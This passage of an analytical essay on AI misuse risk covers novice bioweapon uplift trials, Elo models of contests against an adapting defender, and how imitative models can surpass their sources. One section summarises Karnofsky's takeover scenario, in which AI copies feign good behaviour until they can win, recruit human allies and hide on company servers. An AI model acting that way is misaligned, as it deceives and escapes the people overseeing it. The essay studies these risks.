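Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with beginners. Reflection, which develops the open model Beam, recruited 20 people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous known virus, and did no lab work. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Reflection wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger from models that people can already download, so every participant used AI. The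 trial therefore didn't measure how much better either group did than it would have done without AI.

Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, the lowest possible score, so AI can't have raised their scores. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of the group's total points. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which looks right for the typical participant. But if one beginner in ten could match that person's score, the breadth of uplift would be enormous. With a single case, nobody can tell whether the model or the person was exceptional.

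### Why laboratory results lag behind written ones

The usual explanation is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, and some evidence supports it. Both groups in the Cambridge trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

The results for separate tasks fit this explanation less well. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, though researchers had expected beginners to fail because it depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Cell culture was also the task where AI helped most clearly. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group at molecular cloning, even though much of that work is choosing the right pieces of DNA and the right chemicals, which sounds better suited to a language model.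 According to Hong and colleagues, the models frequently got the sequences and chemicals wrong. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones.

Bad advice was therefore probably a large part of the problem. Researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and at RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the advice was often incorrect. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner may spend a week acting on such an answer, which an expert could often recognise as wrong. In an early version of the study at Los Alamos, a model with voice and video frequently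 told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience is a poor defence, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic skills. The five people who completed the core tasks with no teacher and no AI give this view some support. But 71 others in the same group failed, even though they had a free laboratory and all the materials. Inexperience seems to keep most beginners, but not all, from completing the tasks within two months.

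Unskilled use of the models may also explain some of the gap. In an essay for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti, who helped run the trial, argues that such a trial measures both what a model can do and how well people use it. Participants had four hours of AI training. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might be the quickest way to show what had gone wrong. In Zhang's study, models outperformed their users, which also suggests that people waste some of the help available.

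Among people with AI, neither the amount of text they exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

Another reason for the gap is that a written test gives credit for each question separately, whereas a laboratory project fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose a project has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the chance of completing the project rises to 0.6^5, or about 8%. With 75 people in each group, a trial would on average produce about two successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily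 be luck.

However, multiplying success rates across steps also magnifies relative gains. If success at each of five steps rises from 50% to 60%, a 1.2-fold improvement, the chance of completing all five rises by a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5. Multiplication can therefore explain why so few beginners finish and why a trial struggles to detect a benefit, but not why the benefit would be small. If the models had made every step noticeably easier, completion should have risen by a larger factor than success at any single step. A step where AI doesn't help, as was apparently the case with cloning in 2025, makes the overall gain smaller.

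Real steps aren't independent either. In the Cambridge trial, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, the rates in the table would lead to about 2% completing both without AI and 3% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, so a calculation that treats all beginners as equally able would undercount those who complete both.

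### Objections to the laboratory trial

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the internet-only group did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a benefit of that size.

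The study is much better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% range for AI's effect on completion of about ten percentage points worse to seven points better. The epidemic model in the previous section assumed an AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work, and mid-2025 models probably fell short of that. But the graduates in the epidemic model had three months, rather than the study's eight weeks of half-days.

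Another objection is that paid volunteers don't try as hard as someone with a cause. This is a fair worry about Zhang's study, because most of the people who did the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. It is less convincing for the laboratory trial, where participants received a completion bonus as well as hourly pay and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. If the estimates in the epidemic model are right, most would-be attackers would probably be less persistent than these participants. The trial may therefore make a typical attacker seem more persistent than they would be, even if it understates what a fanatic could do.

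The trial was also harder than a real project in some ways and easier in others. Participants couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while an attacker might have a year. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory, buy the materials without attracting attention and connect all the steps into one project, none of which the trial required. Active Site notes that the harmless virus is generally easier to make than influenza. On balance, the 5% to 7% completion rate probably overstates the share of untrained people who could complete a real project in the same time.

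The most serious objection is that the models are out of date. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the second half of the trial. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by early December 2026. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials of more capable models, and Active Site plans to repeat its own trial.

Higher test scores alone wouldn't show that newer models give beginners the competence of an average expert. Newer models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, according to Hindustan Times, but o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on that test before the trial began, and it still didn't help beginners much. Rodriguez and colleagues give a better reason to expect change. They compared the advice participants received with what 2026 models recommend,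 and found that accuracy rose overall. In one case, a mid-2025 model chose the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, the kind of mistake that held participants back, while a 2026 model chose correctly.

Better cloning advice could have raised the share of the AI group that completed the core tasks to at most 18%, the share that produced the virus, unless the time saved on cloning had let more people produce it. That would be more than three times the actual figure and close to what superforecasters had originally predicted. Reaching it would have required everyone who produced the virus to succeed at cloning too, and a beginner can fail even with perfect advice.

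After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, which looks overconfident now that there is evidence of much better advice on the hardest written part of the work.

Models may also be improving at tasks closer to hands-on lab work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data, including the failed experiments and ambiguous images that published figures leave out. A stuck beginner needs this kind of troubleshooting, but the tasks test the model without a beginner. Robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which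 a language model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot that then assembled DNA correctly, though for now a lone beginner is unlikely to have such a robot.

### How many people gain the skill

None of these studies directly measures breadth of uplift, because they estimate only how much a small group of volunteers improves. The Cambridge trial also had no group of trained specialists, so it can't show how close even its successful beginners came to the competence of an average expert.

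A trial can also hide gains that are offset by losses. If good advice from AI helped two people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and bad advice caused two to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the completion rate would stay the same even though two people had gained a new competence. The total number of capable people, which matters more for danger, wouldn't have changed either. But as models make fewer mistakes, the losses should shrink while the gains remain.

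The main difficulty is that a small rise in the success rate can mean many more capable people, yet be hard to detect. If AI raised the success rate of the epidemic model's 20 million science and engineering graduates by one percentage point, 200,000 more people could do the laboratory work, more than all the biology PhDs in that model. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and they would still need materials and somewhere to work. A trial would need around 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%.

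The laboratory evidence is therefore good enough to reject the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn an ordinary student into a competent virologist in two months, but it falls far short of showing that few people gained a dangerous skill.

Larger and more frequent trials would reduce the uncertainty. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti thinks AI companies or governments could easily share, but it also took four people more than a year of concentrated work. In the METR essay he proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper written tests run in between. Four new frontier models came out during the Cambridge trial, so even at that pace the laboratory results would usually be for models that people had already stopped using.

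## Which catastrophes each route can cause

How much harm beginners could do with a dangerous skill depends on the kind of catastrophe, so even a trial big enough to count the beginners who gain the skill would not measure that harm. Three questions help to sort the kinds of catastrophe: whether some experts already know the method, whether an opponent adapts, and whether one success is enough or many attempts must succeed in a row.

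An AI system can add to the danger just by passing on a method that experts already know, but if experts don't know the method, someone has to discover it first. The task is contested if an opponent adapts. When one success is enough, attackers can fail hundreds of times and still cause the catastrophe, whereas a plan that needs many successes in a row ends with the first failure.

A catastrophe can be well understood and still be hard to carry out. Any army officer could describe how a military coup works, but the plotters have to recruit allies, keep the secret and seize several places without a serious mistake while the government is looking for them. A newly designed virus would be almost the reverse, because nobody yet knows how to make it, but one release might be enough, and most defences would adapt only afterwards.

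### The severity cap

Giving many people a known method increases the number of attacks but not how severe the worst attack can be. In Righetti's epidemic model, for instance, AI coaching makes epidemics more frequent but doesn't change the estimated toll of each one, which has a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths. The toll rises only when the AI system also helps the attacker find a worse virus.

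According to Righetti, a system could provide such help by discovering something new or by spreading sensitive information that a few people already have. Spreading information would not raise the severity cap, but it would make a lone attacker's worst possible attack worse, because lone attackers are now far below the cap. Wide access can therefore increase both the number of attacks and the harm per attack, up to the limit of what somebody already knows.

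An AI system that never had an original idea could still be very dangerous if it had all the knowledge of the scientists in past state weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about two decades. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons meant to cause mass casualties, all without AI. In 1979 an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people.

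It probably doesn't know all of that, since much of the work remains secret and some was never written down. The Soviet methods also relied on factories and a large staff, so knowing them would not let five people do what a state can. A small group's practical limit is therefore lower than the severity cap, and an AI system that did the work of the missing staff would raise that limit closer to the cap.

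Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist today. For a novel weapon to cause a catastrophe, a well-resourced group would have to try to develop one in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. If each step had a 10% chance given the steps before it, the sequence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Sverdlovsk is a reason not to set the chance of release too low, because it shows that a programme can release a weapon by accident.

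### Contests against an opponent who adapts

Making a known virus is hard, but the problem stays the same from one attempt to the next. Armies, police forces and security teams study their attackers and change their behaviour to make the next attempt fail. Success against them therefore depends less on how good an attacker is than on how much better the attacker is than the defender.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, expresses this in a formula. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score in a game is

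1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If there are no draws, A's expected score is A's chance of winning. Equal players each win 50% of the time, and a player rated 400 points higher wins 10 games in 11, or 91%. A's chance of winning ten games in a row is the chance of winning one game raised to the tenth power. A's chance of winning at least one game in 1,000 is one minus the chance of losing all 1,000.

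| Attacker's rating compared with the defender's | Wins one contest | Wins ten in a row | Wins at least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 points weaker | 0.1% | Practically zero | 63% |
| 800 points weaker | 1% | Practically zero | Over 99.9% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.1% | Practically certain |
| 200 points stronger | 76% | 6% | Practically certain |
| 400 points stronger | 91% | 39% | Practically certain |
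| 800 points stronger | 99% | 91% | Practically certain |

An attacker that needs only one success in a thousand tries can succeed even if it is much weaker than the defender. But if it needs ten in a row, it has little chance even with a clear advantage, and needs a lead of about 460 Elo points for even odds. Overcoming a defended state seems to require superiority because the attacker would have to avoid discovery, survive the first response, keep its money and equipment, and beat each new countermeasure, and failing at any of these might end the attempt.

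These numbers only illustrate the structure, because nobody has measured Elo ratings for seizing power. They also assume that ratings stay fixed, which is unlikely in a real conflict. Suppose the defender learns from each defeat and gains 50 points. An attacker who starts 400 points ahead then wins ten in a row only about 2% of the time, instead of 39%. But victories can also bring the attacker money, territory or allies. If the two sides start equal and the attacker gains 50 points from each win, the chance of ten in a row rises from 0.1% to 5%. In this model, the outcome therefore depends heavily on whether defenders act on early warnings and reverse the attacker's early gains.

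In some contests, a side can lose often and still come out ahead. A trader with a 55% chance of winning each of 1,000 equal, even-money bets will make money more than 99.9% of the time, although that chance corresponds to an Elo lead of only 35 points. A small advantage is therefore valuable for slowly accumulating wealth or influence, but nearly useless for a plan that one failure would ruin.

### Numbers in place of skill

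A group can be stronger than its opponent even if its members are individually no stronger than the opponent's. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* bases an argument about AI takeover on this point. He imagines AI systems that can do roughly what a remote worker can do on a computer, and no more. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, and asks whether they could succeed.

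Training such a system would cost far more than running it. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained the first one, around 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

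Karnofsky doubts that switching off the servers would be enough to stop the AI systems. They might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. He expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as most people who later join a revolution do. There might be some warning signs, but revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

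If this is right, AI takeover doesn't require a system that exceeds the best humans at anything. A side with hundreds of millions of competent members could have a high Elo rating even if each member's rating was ordinary. The argument also makes the severity cap less reassuring, because conquest by a larger force is one of the oldest known methods of causing harm. Most people can't use it now because they lack the force.

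The argument is strong on resources but assumes a lot about coordination. Each additional participant makes a secret plan more likely to leak. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plan away, it would stay secret 37% of the time, and with a million copies it would almost never stay secret. But copies of one model would not be independent. They might all keep the secret, or they might share a weakness that lets defenders stop them all in the same way. Hundreds of millions of identical workers are therefore probably less useful than the same number of different people when a task needs varied ideas, and perhaps more useful when it needs loyalty.

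### How large an advantage AI can gain

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform people who work with AI at forecasting or persuasion. Both skills would be useful for taking power, since a plotter has to anticipate what others will do and persuade some of them to help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some of the error in such fields is irreducible. If chance decides much of what happens, skilled people may already be close to the best possible performance, and a far more intelligent system could do little better.

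Forecasting contests are a fairly direct test of whether AI can match human experts. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell further behind, to −20.0, in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference is so small that chance could easily explain it (P = 0.935). Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

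In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison is somewhat shaky because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies considers such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

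By late 2026, AI had caught up with the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting had not failed. Telling the Future notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information, so the professionals probably had help from AI.

But AI would also match people at some point if it were on its way to far surpassing them. *AI is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites chess as the precedent. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and he argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the essay, the human had stopped adding anything to the team by about 2013.

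Chess is an imperfect precedent for forecasting because players can see the whole board and chance plays no part, while a forecaster who reasons perfectly will still be surprised. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible. If the bots' score stays near zero over the next few seasons, that will support Narayanan and Kapoor, and if it climbs well above zero, they were wrong. The rapid rise since 2025 doesn't show which view is right, because both allow AI to catch up.

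Forecasting is also only partly a contested task. Forecasters compete for the best score, but they can't make each other's forecasts worse, and unlike a general, they aren't predicting an enemy who is trying to fool them. Prediction markets are a little more contested because one trader profits from another's mistakes. Hindustan Times reports that one AI forecasting company had made 6% on $100,000 since June, and that a developer at another had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second return is among the best in that market's history, so it may owe a great deal to luck.

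### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people shifted participants' opinions by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

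The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to a charity.

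Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and that changing an opinion or donating to Save the Children hardly counts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also points out that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI has not happened. Volunteers who agree to a 15-minute conversation are admittedly easier to reach than voters who ignore most political messages, but an advantage of more than 50% over champion debaters is hard to call small.

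The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% range −1.7 to 1.6). The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster, rather than by arguing better sentence for sentence. This matters for Karnofsky's argument because an AI that is only as good as an expert word for word can still outperform any expert over a whole conversation.

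Larger numbers don't always help. In the summer forecasting contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of ten. Averaging forecasts is a poor model of hundreds of millions of workers dividing up a project, but the result is a reason not to assume that more copies always make a side stronger.

None of these experiments puts an AI against a human with an equally good AI assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor make that comparison because they expect defenders to have AI too, which would cancel much of the advantage. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or governments doesn't help if the AI systems on every side cooperate against people. The disagreement about takeover therefore depends less on how capable the systems become than on whether people can trust the ones defending them. If people can trust them, an attacking AI faces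 opponents nearly as capable as itself and would need a long run of luck to win, but otherwise it may face almost no competent opposition.

### Assigning catastrophes to routes

Known pathogens are the clearest case of danger from breadth. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having the abilities described in CB-1, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. In February it was still highly uncertain about this. For novel pathogens, the route is disputed. Anthropic compares the AI's role to that of a team of world-class human experts, which would mean the AI substitutes for scarce experts, but a weapon far worse than any natural disease might require insight that no expert has.

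Mass cybercrime is a danger from broad uplift even though defenders adapt, because criminals can move on to weaker targets and lose little when an attempt fails. It doesn't seem to need the most capable systems. Apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest classes of model. This is only moderate evidence, because Anthropic restricts those models more heavily, which may be why they were not misused in other ways.

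Hardened systems, such as well-defended power grids or banks, leave an attacker fewer easy targets. An intrusion usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them, so more skilled attackers have an advantage. This is disputed because attackers can often try again, and a very large number of competent attempts might achieve what previously took a few brilliant ones.

| Catastrophe | Do some experts know the method? | Does an opponent adapt? | Is one success enough? | Main route |
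|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a known pathogen | Yes | Mostly after the first success | Yes | Breadth |
| Epidemic from a novel pathogen | No | Mostly after the first success | Yes | Scarce-expert substitution or a higher ceiling (disputed) |
| Mass cybercrime | Yes | Yes, but attackers can choose weaker targets | No, but failures cost little and the harm adds up | Breadth |
| Attack on hardened systems | In part | Yes | Yes, but each success takes several steps in a row | Higher ceiling (disputed) |
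| AI takeover | Disputed: no, unless large numbers are enough | Yes | Probably not; many successes in a row | Higher ceiling (disputed: Karnofsky argues that human-level systems in great numbers could do it) |

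## How far a system that only recombines what it has learned can reach

Causing a novel epidemic, attacking hardened systems and carrying out an AI takeover may each require more skill than any human expert has. An AI system that learned only by imitating human work can outperform every person it learned from, but only under conditions that some dangerous tasks meet and others don't.

### What counts as interpolation

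Interpolating means estimating a value between known values, and extrapolating means estimating one beyond them. Someone who knows a child's height at six and at eight can interpolate the height at seven, but has to extrapolate to guess it at twenty. For data with many variables, researchers often define the boundary as the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. By this definition, a system interpolates if a new case falls inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates if the case falls outside.

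By this definition, almost no useful AI system interpolates. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points if N is below

2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly inside if N is above it. For 100 dimensions the formula gives about 11 trillion points, and for 200 dimensions about 6 × 10^27. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

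A new point lies outside the convex hull of the earlier points whenever its value on at least one variable is higher or lower than all the earlier values. With 1,000 earlier points, the chance of this on a given variable is 2 in 1,001. Across 1,000 independent variables, the chance that it happens on at least one is 86%. A point can also lie outside the hull while staying within the earlier range on every variable.

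A neural network might still compress images into a form in which interpolation happens. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that represents each image by 512 numbers. When they used only ten of those numbers, 90% of new images fell inside the hull of about a million earlier ones. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They conclude that current AI systems extrapolate, some with superhuman results, so whether a case lies inside the hull reveals little about how well a system will handle it.

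*Over-parameterization* (2022) found that classifying images requires extrapolation even in 64 dimensions, but called its extent "significant yet limited". New photographs therefore seem to lie outside the hull, but not far from it. The definition also fails for some points inside the hull, such as the pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, which is a useless blur. It counts the blur as interpolation and an ordinary new cat photograph as extrapolation, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean when they say that a system can't go beyond its data.

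In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) classifies systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation covers new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of only biological examples.

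Chollet also argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled at a task as they like without making it any better at handling novelty. But skill gained this way is as good a measure of danger as any other skill. The noughts-and-crosses program never loses, although it can't generalise. If the training data cover everything a task requires, an attacker has no reason to care how the system handles anything else. The exception is a contested task, in which an opponent deliberately creates situations that nobody has recorded.

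A definition based on recombination describes what a system can build from human knowledge more accurately than the hull or Chollet's levels do. Suppose the training data contain a set of pieces, S, consisting of facts, methods and skills, along with ways of joining them, such as using the result of one method as the starting point for another. A system is interpolative if everything it can do comes from joining pieces of S in those ways, any number of times, without adding new pieces. Such a system can still produce many new combinations, since 1,000 pieces make 499,500 pairs and more than eight trillion sets of five, most of which nobody can have tried.

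A weakness of this definition is that it doesn't specify the size of a piece. Every possible text, including a proof of any theorem, is a recombination if single letters count as pieces, while a system whose pieces are whole documents can only quote. A sensible size is a fact or step that a practitioner would learn as a unit, but people can disagree about this, and some arguments about whether AI "merely recombines" are about the size of the pieces.

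It is also hard to know what text a modern model was trained on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on text written before 1931. If such a model arrived at a later discovery, it could not simply be repeating it from its training data, provided that data contained no newer text.

### Averaging out errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model that imitates many experts can beat the best of them. They assume that k experts all answer the same kinds of question. A perfect imitator gives answer y to question x with the experts' average probability

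f(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

If a model imitates a group of experts perfectly, picking each answer at random with the same probability that they would give it, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

The result can change if the model favours its most likely answers. Developers control this with a setting called *temperature*, τ. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that in a chess position players find the good move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of three blunders, each 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also finds the good move 40% of the time. This rises to 57% at 0.5 and 99.7% at 0.1. Close to zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move, the one that would win a vote among the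 players it learned from.

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If 11 judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when the judges are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, the sources can be much weaker, because wrong answers rarely agree. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have known beforehand. The study simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and believed false versions of the rest. A small language model that learned from all of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about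 20 experts knew the right answer, and the other 80 were split among many wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games played by real people, using chess because players have ratings. They took a database of about a billion online games, kept only those by players below a certain rating, and trained small models to predict the next move. The models received the games as text, without the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

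At a temperature near zero, the models trained on games by players rated at most 1,000 and at most 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500. By the Elo formula, the first would win more than nine games in ten against the strongest player it had learned from. The improvement came mostly from avoiding blunders. Compared with a temperature of 1, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

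A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1,000 plays like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 does not play like one rated 2,000 who makes random mistakes. If so, stronger players share their remaining errors. This explanation fits the finding that players' moves in the same position varied less as the rating limit rose. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, mainly in the opening and the endgame.

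Zhang and colleagues caution that none of this is evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise. But a system that only removes errors can be dangerous when a project has many steps and a single blunder ruins it. An expert who blunders on 5% of steps completes a 20-step project 36% of the time. If averaging over many experts cut the error rate to 1%, the project would succeed 82% of the time, even though the experts already knew every step.

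### Choosing the right source

Voting fails when non-experts outnumber experts and believe the same myth. A model can still do well by answering each question as the people who understand the subject would, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill selection*. Nobody has to tell the model who the experts are, as long as people write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a model that imitates the text scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. If each writes half the text in both fields, the model scores only 60%. Abreu and colleagues prove that to beat both of two experts, a and b, a plain imitator must satisfy

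E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert answers a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all the questions. Put simply, the person who writes more about a question must usually be the one who answers it better.

Abreu and colleagues divided fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert good knowledge of only some areas. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, a model that learned from enough of them was almost always right. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

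Skill selection probably explains much of how one chatbot can be competent in hundreds of fields, and it is enough to give a beginner access to an ordinary specialist's knowledge. It is less reliable for openly dangerous subjects. Weapons specialists have strong reasons not to publish, while amateurs and novelists can write freely, so a model may learn popular myths better than it learns how the work is actually done. This is only partly reassuring, because many of the skills needed to make a weapon are ordinary laboratory skills that experts describe at length.

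### Combining facts that nobody held together

Sometimes no single source contains the answer to a question, but several contain parts of it. One expert might know which town an engineer was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town. Neither can say which river runs through the engineer's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might produce the answer.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether a one-billion-parameter model could combine facts from different experts. The model learned nearly all the individual facts, along with 80,000 two-step questions and answers that each drew on a single expert's knowledge. On two-step questions that required facts from two experts, it was right 34% of the time, while guessing from patterns in the data would have been right 20% of the time. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the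 model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering, it was right over 60% of the time.

The 34% figure shows that a system can know two facts and still fail to join them. It is probably a poor guide to current systems, which are far larger and often write out their reasoning. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the intermediate fact turns the problem back into skill selection, since each step then needs only one expert's knowledge.

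In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson showed how valuable such combinations can be in real science. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge that is implicit in published papers but unnoticed because the papers belong to fields whose researchers don't read each other's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) explains Swanson's method with three topics, A, B and C. Some papers connect A with B and others connect B with C, but none connects A with C.

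Swanson's best-known case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers narrow. *EpiphaNet* (2010) recounts that a few papers had reported unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells in patients, while papers in a separate field had reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson, who was not a physician, proposed that fish oil might help these patients. Three years later, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) cited a controlled trial with 32 patients, which concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. The trial was small and its conclusion cautious, but according to Bekhuis, clinical researchers have independently confirmed much of Swanson's work.

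An interpolative system could therefore go beyond what any expert knows, even with nothing new in its data. It could in principle exceed the severity cap by drawing a conclusion that the experts had missed. Swanson saw that his method could apply here, and Bekhuis lists the use of viruses as weapons among the subjects in which Swanson found overlooked connections.

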